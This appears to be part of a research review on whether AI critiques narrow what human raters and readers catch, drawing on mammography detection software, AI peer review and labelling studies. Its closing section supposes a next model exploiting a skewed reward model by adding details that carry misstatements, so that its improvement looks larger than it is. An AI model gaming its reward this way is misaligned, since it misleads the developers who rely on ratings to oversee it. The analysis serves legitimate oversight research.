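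Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged the images before seeing the results. For findings it did not flag, the figures were 7% and 8%, a difference too small to be reliable. The second group barely changed its answers after seeing the results, so it serves as a rough unaided comparison, and the experiment gives no clear sign that the AI narrowed what radiologists looked for. But most of the unflagged findings were not present, so the 7% and 8% are not detection rates. The form also listed all 33 findings for every image, which would have reminded radiologists to consider those the AI had not flagged, a reminder that raters don't get from a blank space for further flaws.

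Judging first took no more time, but it had drawbacks. The AI was right on 94% of findings, radiologists who saw its results immediately on 91%, and radiologists who judged first on 90%. The judge-first group rarely changed their minds, so they missed most of the improvement the AI could have offered. They considered the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported something the AI had not flagged.

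*From Tool to Teammate* describes a way to make disagreements harder to ignore. In a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made an independent diagnosis, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, which was not a significant difference. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. A similar summary could help raters by showing the flaws they found beside those the critic found, so that neither list replaces the other.

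If raters write their own critique first, the critic cannot affect what they have already found. In the formula, *h′* would then equal *h*, but only if raters search as carefully as they would without an AI. Raters who know that the critic will list flaws afterwards may search less carefully. Fogliato and colleagues could not test this, because every radiologist in their experiment knew that the AI's results would appear.

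## Mammogram readers and the cancers their detection software did not mark

Radiologists have worked with a kind of critic since 1998, when US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms (breast X-rays). The software marks spots that could be cancer, and a reader, who may be a radiologist or another trained professional, then decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. A tumour that the software fails to mark is like a flaw that an AI critique leaves out, and a mark on healthy tissue is much like a flaw that a critique hallucinates. Biopsies and later screening rounds establish who had cancer, so researchers can check whether readers miss more of the unmarked tumours when they use the software.

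### The same mammograms with and without marks

A British trial had 50 readers judge 180 cases twice, once with detection software called ImageChecker and once without. On average, the software made no significant difference. But it had missed only about 16 of the cancers in the trial, too few to show how readers respond when a mark is missing. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases containing 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had failed to mark.

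Twenty readers from the trial read the new set of mammograms with the software's marks and called back only 52% of the women with cancer. The researchers had not expected the figure to be so low and could not tell whether the software had caused it or the mammograms were unusually hard. They then gave the same mammograms, without marks, to 19 other readers, who called back 68% of the women with cancer. The table shows how often each group made the right decision.

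| Type of case | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10 cases) | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place (11 cases) | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks at all (9 cases) | 46% | 21% |
| No cancer, some marks | 87% | 92% |
| No cancer, no marks | 88% | 94% |

When the software made no marks on a mammogram, readers who used it found fewer than half as many cancers as readers without it. Both groups saw the same images, so the difficulty of the unmarked cancers cannot explain the gap, though difficulty might explain the result of the code review experiment.

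Differences between the two groups of readers might explain some of the gap. The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. The readers with software also found fewer of the correctly marked cancers, although that difference was not statistically significant, and called back fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to call anyone back. If that reluctance caused the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers and had the same effect on the other cancers, it would account for 9 of the 25 points lost on unmarked mammograms and most of the 13 points lost where the marks were in the wrong place.

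Experienced readers who looked again, knowing where each tumour was, judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. With those six excluded, readers found 54% of the cancers on mammograms the software did not mark when they worked without it, and 33% when they used it. The difference is still statistically significant, but it comes from only five cancers.

The readers did not seem to notice how much the software was missing. It missed about a third of the cancers in the original trial and two thirds in the new set, but four of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought the proportion was the same. Five thought its marks were more useful than in the trial because they saw fewer distracting ones. Raters could have the same trouble with an AI critic that does well on familiar questions and badly on a new kind, since they would see only what it flagged.

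Patient Care, a medical news outlet, describes a study that found a smaller loss. Among cancers diagnosed within a year, doctors found 82.7% of those the software marked when they read without it and 83.1% when they used it. For cancers it did not mark, they found 37.4% without it and 30.1% with it. At those rates, the software would have to mark about 95% of all cancers for the 0.4-point gain to offset the 7.3-point loss.

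That threshold is much higher than the 0.41 to 0.43 in the earlier examples because doctors already found most of the marked cancers on their own. A critic adds only the flaws people would have missed, so one that mostly points out obvious flaws does little to offset any drop in how many unmarked flaws people find.

### Which readers gained and which lost

The average result of the British trial also hid differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the trial's data, in which every reader had judged every case both with and without the software. They measured each reader's skill as the share of women with cancer the reader called back, minus the share of healthy women called back. They measured a cancer's difficulty by how many readers missed it without the software.

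With the software, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, or about 32 extra correct decisions out of nearly 2,000. The six most skilled readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers when they had the software, or about 13 fewer correct decisions out of 89.

The software tended to miss the same cancers that people missed. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. Without the software, the most skilled readers found 92% of the easier cancers and 40% of the harder ones, while the other readers found 90% and 29%. Skill made the most difference on the harder cancers, where the software seldom marked the cancer correctly and may have weakened the skilled readers' own judgement.

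This evidence is exploratory because the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the results. They also identified the six best readers from their unaided performance, so some of the six were probably lucky in that session and would tend to score lower in another, whatever the software did. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because skill by their measure was not significantly related to the share of cancers a reader found (p = 0.08), but that is weak reassurance. When they divided the cancers by whether the software had marked them correctly, they found no significant effect on either group. The reanalysis is therefore better evidence that the software's effect varied between readers than that narrowing caused the variation.

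More recent AI can also mislead experts. In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI advice seriously impaired the performance of radiologists at every level of expertise (Imaging Technology News, 2023). Dratsch told Inside Precision Medicine that his team had expected less experienced radiologists to be particularly susceptible. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases (AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*). More experienced raters may therefore make better judgements unaided and still be misled by a critic's mistakes.

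### Failing to see a tumour and deciding to ignore it

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have searched an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something suspicious and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. Either would count as narrowing, but a reminder to search the whole image would help only if readers were searching less thoroughly.

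Eye tracking can help tell the two apart. In July 2026, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published an experiment in which ten readers judged mammograms unaided, then judged them again six weeks later with commercial AI software (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*). The readers worked in Britain's national screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. The final test set had 60 cases, 40 of them cancers, and the AI had missed 14 of the cancers.

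On the 14 cancers the software did not mark, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Their eye movements changed much less. Fixations, or pauses of the gaze on one point, fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, and their average length fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. These changes of 4 to 6% seem too small to explain why readers found little more than half as many of the cancers. Many readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it, but averages over a whole case do not show whether they looked at the right spot.

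The readers also called back fewer of the healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI, compared with 21% without it. In one example, the AI placed three marks on a healthy woman's mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wanted further tests when they read the images unaided, but only two did after seeing the marks. A low score may have reassured them about something they had found suspicious. The readers always used the AI on their second reading, so practice or a general increase in reluctance to call women back could also have contributed to both changes.

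Laboratory experiments also suggest that marks influence how people judge things they have already seen. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to misidentify a tumour when it lay outside the software's mark. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people more often mistook cancers for harmless lumps when the software had marked the wrong place. The researchers have seen this in some of their other experiments but not all.

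Marks can also affect the search. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, point out that people do not clearly remember where they have looked and can rarely check everything, so they have to decide when to stop. Relevant cues lead them to stop early. *The message matters* cites several experiments in which, when the software's mark was missing or in the wrong place, people missed more cancers than they would have without the software.

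Readers can look at less of an image without becoming less accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, they looked longer at the tumours, covered less of the breast and became more accurate overall. If the AI usually marks the right place, looking there may be more useful than looking elsewhere. But readers might then miss more of the tumours the AI did not mark, and an overall accuracy figure would not show this.

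In an experiment with chest X-rays, marks had the opposite effect on coverage. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 images with simulated AI boxes and again without them at least two weeks later. When a box correctly marked a nodule (a small, rounded spot in the lung), the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. They seem to have confirmed the marked nodule and then continued searching.

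The same study included 12 images with a nodule and no box. One radiologist judged eight of them correctly in the session where no images had boxes, but only two in the session where other images did. The other two radiologists did slightly better in the session with boxes, going from seven to eight and from five to seven. Together, the three went from 20 correct judgements out of 36 to 17. The radiologist who did much worse had agreed with the simulated AI on almost 95% of all images. An average over the three would not describe any of them, though 12 images are too few to establish a stable difference between people.

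### More cancers found in screening

These experiments contain far more AI errors than a screening programme would see, because the researchers wanted to study how readers respond to errors. Studies in real programmes measure the overall result of using AI, which has been good so far. Gommers (2026) reviews the main ones in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to the standard practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, and it cut the reading workload by 44%. A Danish programme found 17% more cancers after it introduced AI, with 32% fewer false alarms and 34% less reading work, although that study compared two periods instead of assigning women at random.

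Readers can still be missing more of the cancers that the AI doesn't mark. Suppose standard reading finds 100 cancers, 90 that the AI would have marked and 10 that it wouldn't. With AI support, readers find 129. That total might include 119 marked cancers and all 10 unmarked ones, or 124 marked cancers and only 5 unmarked ones. A trial that reports only the total can't show which happened. In the second case, readers would have missed half of the unmarked cancers that they find in standard reading, a loss about as steep as the one in Nottingham.

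MASAI also used AI to decide how many people should read each mammogram. One experienced radiologist read those with low AI scores, and two radiologists read those with high scores. If two people each have an independent 50% chance of finding a tumour, at least one of them will find it 75% of the time. Removing one reader therefore lowers detection even if the other searches as carefully as before. The remaining radiologist may also have searched less carefully, knowing that the case had a low AI score. To measure narrowing in such a programme, researchers would have to separate these two effects.

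Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, could provide part of the answer. Some were visible on the last mammogram, but readers missed them. Fewer interval cancers after AI-supported reading would be good evidence that the programme misses fewer cancers overall. Researchers would still need to check the AI's original output for each one to learn whether a larger share of the remaining misses were cancers it had not flagged.

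### Reading first without the marks

Radiology long ago adopted the practice of having readers form their own judgement first, as Tufano and colleagues recommended for code review. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration requires readers to view an image without computer-aided detection (CAD) before they use it.

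Telling readers to look at the films first may not be enough, however. Alberdi and colleagues told their readers to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output, and readers with the software still found fewer of the unmarked cancers than readers without it. They had a printout with the marks as they worked and did not have to record a decision before consulting it, so they could have looked at the marks early or changed their minds about something they had already found.

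Hiding the marks at first should be more effective. A small study reported in AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* suggested that this could improve readers' performance. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* also reports signs of a benefit when cancers are rare and readers can call up the marks themselves. But the evidence it reviews is indirect. One experiment compared each of two ways of presenting marks with showing no marks, but didn't compare the two with each other. Another compared them directly, but included many more cancers than readers would see in screening and showed them some mammograms more than once. Other researchers have suggested that reading without the marks first also has drawbacks.

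Gommers compared two ways of showing AI marks to nine radiologists. In both conditions, the AI's overall category for the case appeared as soon as the radiologist opened the images. The marks appeared at the same time in one condition and only on request in the other. Neither accuracy nor reading time differed significantly, and radiologists averaged about 35 seconds per case in each condition. In both conditions, correct AI results improved their performance and incorrect ones seemed to reduce it.

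The risk category may explain why the timing of the marks mattered so little, since a radiologist who sees a low-risk label on opening a case already knows the AI's opinion. If a critic's overall score appears before the rater has read the answer, hiding the detailed comments might also make little difference. Seven of the nine radiologists still preferred to see the marks only on request, and three of those seven would also have liked the category delayed.

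Marks shown from the start do not reliably save time. The chest X-ray readers took longer with correct boxes, and the median reading time in Nottingham was 25 seconds when the AI displayed no marks and 34 seconds when it displayed four or more. Some of that difference may come from the images, since a complicated mammogram probably gets more marks. Reading every case unaided first adds a step, but Fogliato and colleagues found with veterinary radiologists that it does not always lengthen the work.

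A stricter way to protect the unaided reading is to treat the AI as a separate reader. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, which Gommers also describes, two radiologists and an AI assessed every mammogram independently. If any of them flagged a case, radiologists discussed it before deciding whether to call the woman back. During the first reading, radiologists therefore could not be reassured by the lack of an AI flag on a particular image.

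Compared with two radiologists alone, one radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers and, after discussion, called back 4% fewer women. Two radiologists with the AI found nearly 7% more cancers, but they needed 46% more discussions to settle disagreements and called back 5% more women. A tumour that only one radiologist had flagged could still be dismissed in these discussions if colleagues took the lack of an AI mark as evidence against it.

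Comparing separate lists of flaws from a rater and a critic might take longer than comparing two readings of a mammogram, because two written complaints can partly overlap. But the lists would let a developer count the flaws that people find and the critic misses.

### Judging text and code

A mark on an image shows the reader where to look without giving a reason, so the reader has to work out what might be wrong there. The form of the mark may still matter. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers were more likely to call back healthy women when the software's marks were larger. Larger marks may have covered more suspicious-looking tissue, so this does not prove that size alone persuades people.

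A written critique also describes the problem, so unlike a mark, it could narrow attention by suggesting what kind of flaw to look for. A rater who has just read three comments about missing details may start judging the rest of an answer for completeness and overlook a false statement in a sentence they read carefully. The mammogram experiments cannot measure this effect, because their marks don't describe the problem.

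Cancers are also much rarer than flaws in AI-written answers. Gommers reports that Dutch screening found cancer in 0.72% of women who took part in 2024, while unassisted raters in OpenAI's 2022 experiment found something to criticize in 54% of the model's answers. This difference in rates affects what a reader can reasonably conclude when the software marks nothing.

Suppose an AI marks 90% of the cases that have a problem and half of those that don't. If 7 women in every 1,000 have cancer, an unmarked mammogram has about a 1 in 700 chance of showing one. If half of all answers contain a serious flaw, an unmarked answer has a 1 in 6 chance of containing one. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that it can be rational for a mammogram reader to be reassured by the absence of a mark, but it would be a serious mistake for a rater of those answers.

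Kunar and colleagues note that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even without software, so detection rates from real screening should not be applied to raters. The experiments are a closer match in this respect, since half of the cases in the 2004 set and two thirds of those in Nottingham were cancers. Readers in these experiments still did much worse on the cancers the software had missed.

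A mammogram reader also makes one main decision for each woman. If the reader finds one tumour and calls her back, further tests can reveal a second, so it matters less if the reader stopped searching after the first. But an answer can contain several unrelated flaws, and its score should reflect all of them. The closest match to an accurate but incomplete critique would be a mammogram with two tumours where the software marked only one. None of these experiments measured how often readers find the other tumour.

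## Scientific peer review: which faults AI reviewers raise and how they sway readers

A written critique could change what readers count as a fault only if it contains different criticisms from the ones they would make themselves. Peer review is a good place to check whether AI critiques differ in this way. Before a journal or conference accepts a scientific paper, several researchers separately read it and write down its faults. Some journals publish these reviews, so researchers can compare an AI's criticisms of a paper with those of experts who never saw the AI's.

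Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, did this for 82 papers, 73 of them from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* and its other sister journals. The AI reviewers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, could open each paper's supplementary files and code, search the web, and make up to five criticisms. Forty-five scientists from the papers' fields spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms by people and AIs was correct, how significant it was and whether it came with enough evidence.

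GPT-5.2 did best, with 60.0% of its criticisms fully meeting all three standards, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated highest on each paper. The other two AIs did not differ significantly from that reviewer. But 14% to 18% of the AIs' criticisms were wrong, compared with 8% of the top-rated human's. The limit of five criticisms may also have raised the AIs' scores by encouraging them to leave out their weakest points, while human reviews averaged almost nine criticisms.

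### The same places, with different complaints

The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to identify matching criticisms and corrected the results for its error rate. The table shows how many of one human reviewer's criticisms other reviewers also raised.

| Compared with | Criticized the same part of the paper | Made the same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI | 64.2% | 27.1% |
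| Three AIs together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

One AI repeated a person's criticisms about as often as a second person did. (In the code review comparison, ChatGPT raised only 10% of the human reviewers' issues.) But for 37% of the human criticisms, an AI criticized the same part of the paper only for a different reason, compared with 18% for a second person. Such a critique might direct a rater to a figure they would have questioned anyway, but with a different objection, and the rater might then stop looking for other problems with that figure. The study could not test this, because the human reviewers never saw the AI's criticisms.

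About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, although they rated fewer of them highly significant.

The three AIs raised the same criticisms much more often than people did. When the researchers paired each criticism by one reviewer with each criticism by another, 20.9% of the pairs from two AIs made the same point, compared with 3.4% of those from two people. Part of this gap comes from list length, because longer lists lower the highest possible match rate. Two identical lists of four criticisms produce 4 matches among 16 pairs, or 25%, while two identical lists of nine produce 9 among 81, or 11%. By this rough standard, the AI lists are close to their maximum and the human lists are well below theirs. Giving each rater a critique from a different AI might therefore do little to vary what they look for.

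### True complaints that the field does not share

The scientists could also comment on the reviews in their own words. The researchers sorted 260 comments about the AIs' weaknesses into 16 types. In 54 comments, the scientists said an AI had criticized something normal in the field, and in 46 they called its demands too harsh or beyond the scope of the paper. Another 37 were about information that an AI called missing although the paper contained it.

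The two kinds of mistaken criticism need different remedies, as an example of each shows. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models. The paper describes the correction and gives the equation, so a rater could reject this hallucinated flaw by finding the passage. GPT-5.2 wrote that a particle physics paper lacked details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN, the physics laboratory, keeps them internally and authors are not expected to publish them.

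A rater who checked the second complaint against the paper would find it accurate and, without knowing the field, might then mark the paper down for following normal practice. The complaint is not hallucinated, and it is not necessarily trivial, because it would be a fair request in some fields. Here the critic has applied a general standard in place of the field's own, and a rater who accepts the complaint adopts that standard too.

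Scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for scrutinizing statistics and methods, and next most often for inspecting the code. Reviewing a paper on quantum wavefunctions, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the code and found that readers could not tell which version the authors had used. The expert was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long. AI reviewers thus seem more thorough with problems they can check in the files, and less reliable about what a field considers acceptable.

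Because these comments were optional, they are better evidence of the kinds of weakness than of how common each one is. They also seem partly inconsistent with the ratings, in which the AIs' correct criticisms were more significant on average than those of the top-rated human. The AIs may have exaggerated some small problems but devoted most of their five criticisms to important ones.

### What authors and reviewers said at AAAI-26

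AI reviewers with more room to write drew more complaints about raising trivial points. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of 22,977 papers a clearly labelled AI review with no score or recommendation, alongside at least two human reviews. For *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversaw them.

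Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, they scored 0.67 higher for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points that respondents had not considered. Respondents thought the AI reviews did worse on the other three criteria, overemphasizing minor issues, making more technical errors and giving more unhelpful suggestions. In written comments, people most often criticized the AI's poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance, then its nitpicking.

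A separate test gives some support to the complaint about judgement. The researchers made 783 copies of published papers, planted one flaw in each, and had another AI model check whether the review system mentioned it. The system caught 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of the flaws in significance. The part of the system dedicated to significance had caught 53% of the latter, so the system dropped some of these flaws when it compiled its final review. In the earlier formula, *c* is lowest for the flaws that take the broadest judgement to recognize.

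Among reviewers and the senior researchers, 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. This suggests that few people simply adopted the AI's opinion, but it is weak evidence against narrowing because people rarely notice the flaws they miss. The survey was also voluntary, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

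### Four raters and one critique

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that whoever writes a critique should not also decide how much it counts. In a small feasibility study of this idea, they had ChatGPT 5.1 write a critique, without a score, of a paper that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had rejected for 2025. Four researchers read the critique and rated the paper. They could also open the paper, and two did.

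The raters gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. On this scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it, so the raters' scores were all borderline, whereas the original scores ranged from clear rejection to clear acceptance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored the raters near the middle. Both raters who opened the paper gave it a 5.

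Closer agreement could mean that the critique helped people judge the paper accurately, or that they all inherited the same error. Suppose each rating is off by a shared error, which comes from the critique, and a personal error, which differs from one rater to the next. If the typical sizes of these errors are *s* and *p*, and the errors are independent, the average of *n* ratings is typically off by

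√(*s*² + *p*²/*n*)

Adding raters reduces the effect of their personal errors on the average rating, but not the effect of an error they all share. If four reviewers work separately, with personal errors of 2 points and no shared error, their average is typically off by 1 point. If a shared critique cuts their personal errors to 0.5 but adds a shared error of 1.5, the spread of their ratings will be a quarter as large, yet their average will be off by about 1.5 points. With a better critique that adds a shared error of only 0.5, the average would be off by about 0.6. The raters would agree equally well with either critique, because the spread between their ratings depends only on their personal errors.

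These numbers are invented, and they assume that a paper has a correct score. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can establish a correct score for criteria such as novelty or future importance at the time of the decision. Some disagreement between reviewers may therefore reflect legitimate differences in what they value, and a shared critique that removed that disagreement would lose information. Disagreement is common, and *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) cites an analysis that attributed half of the variation in scores at NeurIPS, another AI conference, to reviewers' subjectivity.

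*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores were also better at predicting which papers conferences accepted, but this does not prove they were more accurate, because the people making those decisions could see the human reviews.

The feasibility study cannot show that the shared critique caused its four raters to agree. Wang and colleagues chose this paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed widely, so almost any new group would probably have disagreed less. If half of all reviewers would give the paper a 5 or a 6, as two of the original four did, four new reviewers would all do so about one time in 16 without any influence from the AI. The original reviewers also wrote their own critiques, and their scores date from after the authors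 had replied.

The critique's text did not require a borderline score either. When the researchers had ChatGPT rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8. They suspect it favoured its own work, but it also inferred an 8 from two of the four human critiques, so it may just score generously.

A larger experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly give some reviewers of each paper the same critique, others a different critique each, and the rest none. Planting flaws in the papers would let researchers measure narrowing too.

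### Feedback on the review instead of the paper

AI feedback can also make reviewers do more work. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment on about 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. The researchers selected half of the reviews to receive feedback from a system based on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The feedback arrived about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, and reviewers could ignore it.

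Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The first figure excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but got none, mostly because the AI rated them good enough already. Even if none of those reviewers revised anything, at least 22% of the whole selected group did, so feedback did increase revisions. Those who revised after feedback adopted 12,222 suggestions, about 2.4 each, and added 80 words on average. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative.

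The reviewers selected to receive AI feedback also had longer discussions with authors and changed their scores more often after the authors replied. A changed score suggests that the reviewer reconsidered the paper, the opposite of what we would expect if the AI had made reviewers passive. Thakkar and colleagues, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, note that the selected group includes people who ignored the feedback, so the average may understate the effect on those who used it.

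This is good evidence that an AI comment can prompt more thought. But the AI commented on the reviewer's draft and, by design, added no criticisms of the paper. It asked reviewers to make vague complaints specific, pointed to passages that might answer their questions, and suggested rewording unprofessional remarks. Reviewers had also committed to their own list of faults before they saw any feedback. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when reviewers start from an AI's list. It also did not measure whether the feedback led reviewers to find more of a paper's flaws.

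*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports another randomized experiment, run at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Some reviewers were banned from using language models, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their writing. Average scores and acceptance rates were almost identical under the two policies, and reviewers with access to AI wrote slightly longer reviews. The permissive policy still banned asking a model for a paper's weaknesses, so most of these reviewers may never have read an AI critique, but 36.5% of those under that policy admitted in a later survey to at least one forbidden use. Average scores can also stay the same while reviewers' complaints become more alike.

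Human reviewers may rarely catch some flaws. The ICML researchers cite an experiment at another machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that someone had inserted into a paper. If human detection, *h*, is that close to zero, narrowing what reviewers look for can hardly lower it, and a critic that catches the flaw even occasionally could help.

### Deciding which criticisms to keep

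AI reviewers can produce far more complaints than a person has time to check. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, argue that the hard part is now deciding which complaints the evidence supports. They distinguish omission, when a review misses a major flaw, from overcritique, when it keeps a major complaint that it should drop or tone down. As with CriticGPT, longer lists of complaints may reduce omission but increase overcritique.

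Zhang and colleagues' system, EquiReview-R, starts with an existing AI review and gathers the strongest evidence for and against each complaint. It then keeps, narrows, merges or removes the complaint. After revising the list, it searches for missing flaws twice, once with the list in view and once without it. They include the second search because an existing list may draw the system's attention away from other problems, much as AI critiques might narrow what human raters look for.

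In a test on 271 papers not used to develop it, EquiReview-R reduced the share of papers with major overcritique from 15.5% to 8.1%, and omission was no worse. A comparison system used about the same amount of computation to generate more complaints without revising the old ones. It produced 22 complaints per paper, compared with 13 for EquiReview-R, and overcritique affected 17.3% of papers.

AI models from one family, GPT-5.6, made all the judgements behind these figures. If the judges share the system's blind spots, their approval has the same weakness as agreement among raters who all read the same critique. The complaint about CERN's unpublished details would be hard to judge this way, because the paper's text supports it. The system also assesses how much a complaint matters, but a model unfamiliar with the field's customs could get that wrong too.

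Zhang and colleagues also did not test how a filtered review affects its readers. Such a review could leave out many valid criticisms. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from the *Nature*-family reviews, GPT-5.4 could make up to 15 criticisms per paper. An AI judge found 95% of them correct, significant and well supported, but they covered only 42% of the human criticisms that had met the same standard.

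## Whether the critic's choice of flaws shapes the next model's training

When critiques change which flaws raters report, they also change the scores that developers use for training. If assisted raters report more missing details and fewer subtle misstatements, a reward model trained on their scores will penalize missing details more heavily than subtle misstatements. The next language model then learns mainly to avoid leaving out details. If the developer trains the next critic on ratings from people who worked with the old one, the new critic may emphasize the same flaws. Training could then unintentionally give less and less weight to a kind of flaw that the first critic seldom mentioned.

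No published experiment seems to follow this path from start to finish, but several test parts of it.

### How a steady average can hide a large shift

An invented example makes the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose answers contain equal numbers of missing details and misstatements, and unaided raters find 50% of each. The critic flags 80% of the missing details but only 10% of the misstatements. Raters keep 95% of true flags and find 15% of the flaws the critic leaves out. The earlier formula then gives these detection rates:

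missing details: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.79

misstatements: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.23

The average is 51%, so a developer who checked only the total would see almost no change. But if every reported flaw takes one point off an answer's score, a missing detail now lowers the score by 0.79 points on average and a misstatement by 0.23, whereas each used to lower it by 0.50. A reward model that predicts these scores will penalize a missing detail more than three times as much as a misstatement.

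The next model can exploit that difference. For example, it might add sentences that supply missing details but sometimes get a fact wrong. Under unaided ratings, these sentences raise its score only if they introduce fewer than one misstatement per detail supplied, but under assisted ratings they raise it even with three misstatements per detail.

Progress would also look greater than it was. Say the first model's answers contain 100 missing details and 100 misstatements, and assisted raters report 102 of these 200 flaws. The next model's answers contain only 40 missing details but 150 misstatements. Assisted raters now report about 66 flaws, a fall of 35%, although the true total has fallen by only 5%.

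Narrowing doesn't harm detection when the critic flags every kind of flaw more reliably than people find it. If the critic flags 60% of the misstatements and raters keep 95% of those flags, they report at least 57% of the misstatements, even if they find none themselves. In this example, assistance improves detection of any kind of flaw that the critic flags more than 44% of the time. A critic that flags 90% of one kind and 60% of the other can still shift the weights, because the detection rates become 87% and 63%. But raters penalize both kinds more often than they did alone.

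### Labels that move towards the AI's suggestions

Any effect on the next model's training begins with people's labels, and there is good evidence that AI suggestions can change those labels a great deal. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked online workers to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 themes. Without help, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested for the same excerpts. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how they were displayed.

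The suggestions also changed how common some themes seemed. A majority of workers judged that 4 excerpts showed people basing their vaccine decisions on data when they had no suggestions, compared with 19 when workers saw the suggestions as text. The workers were no faster with help, but they felt more confident.

The researchers then scored GPT-4's suggestions against both sets of human labels. On a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, the same suggestions scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen them. A developer who tested a critic against ratings from people who had AI help could mistake this kind of agreement for accuracy.

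Themes in a conversation are a matter of interpretation, and unaided workers often disagreed about them, so workers may have had little reason to resist a plausible suggestion. By contrast, a rater can test a claim about a program by running it. The experiment therefore shows how much suggestions can change labels when there is no fact to check, but it is a poor estimate of their effect on tasks where raters can check the facts.

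Raters can also change their criteria in response to the language model outputs they grade. Shankar and colleagues (2024) found this in *Who Validates the Validators?* and called it criteria drift, comparing it to teachers adjusting a marking scheme as common mistakes turn up. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports the same behaviour in people and in language models, but raises the question of whether it reflects a real change of standards or just a reaction to the examples at hand.

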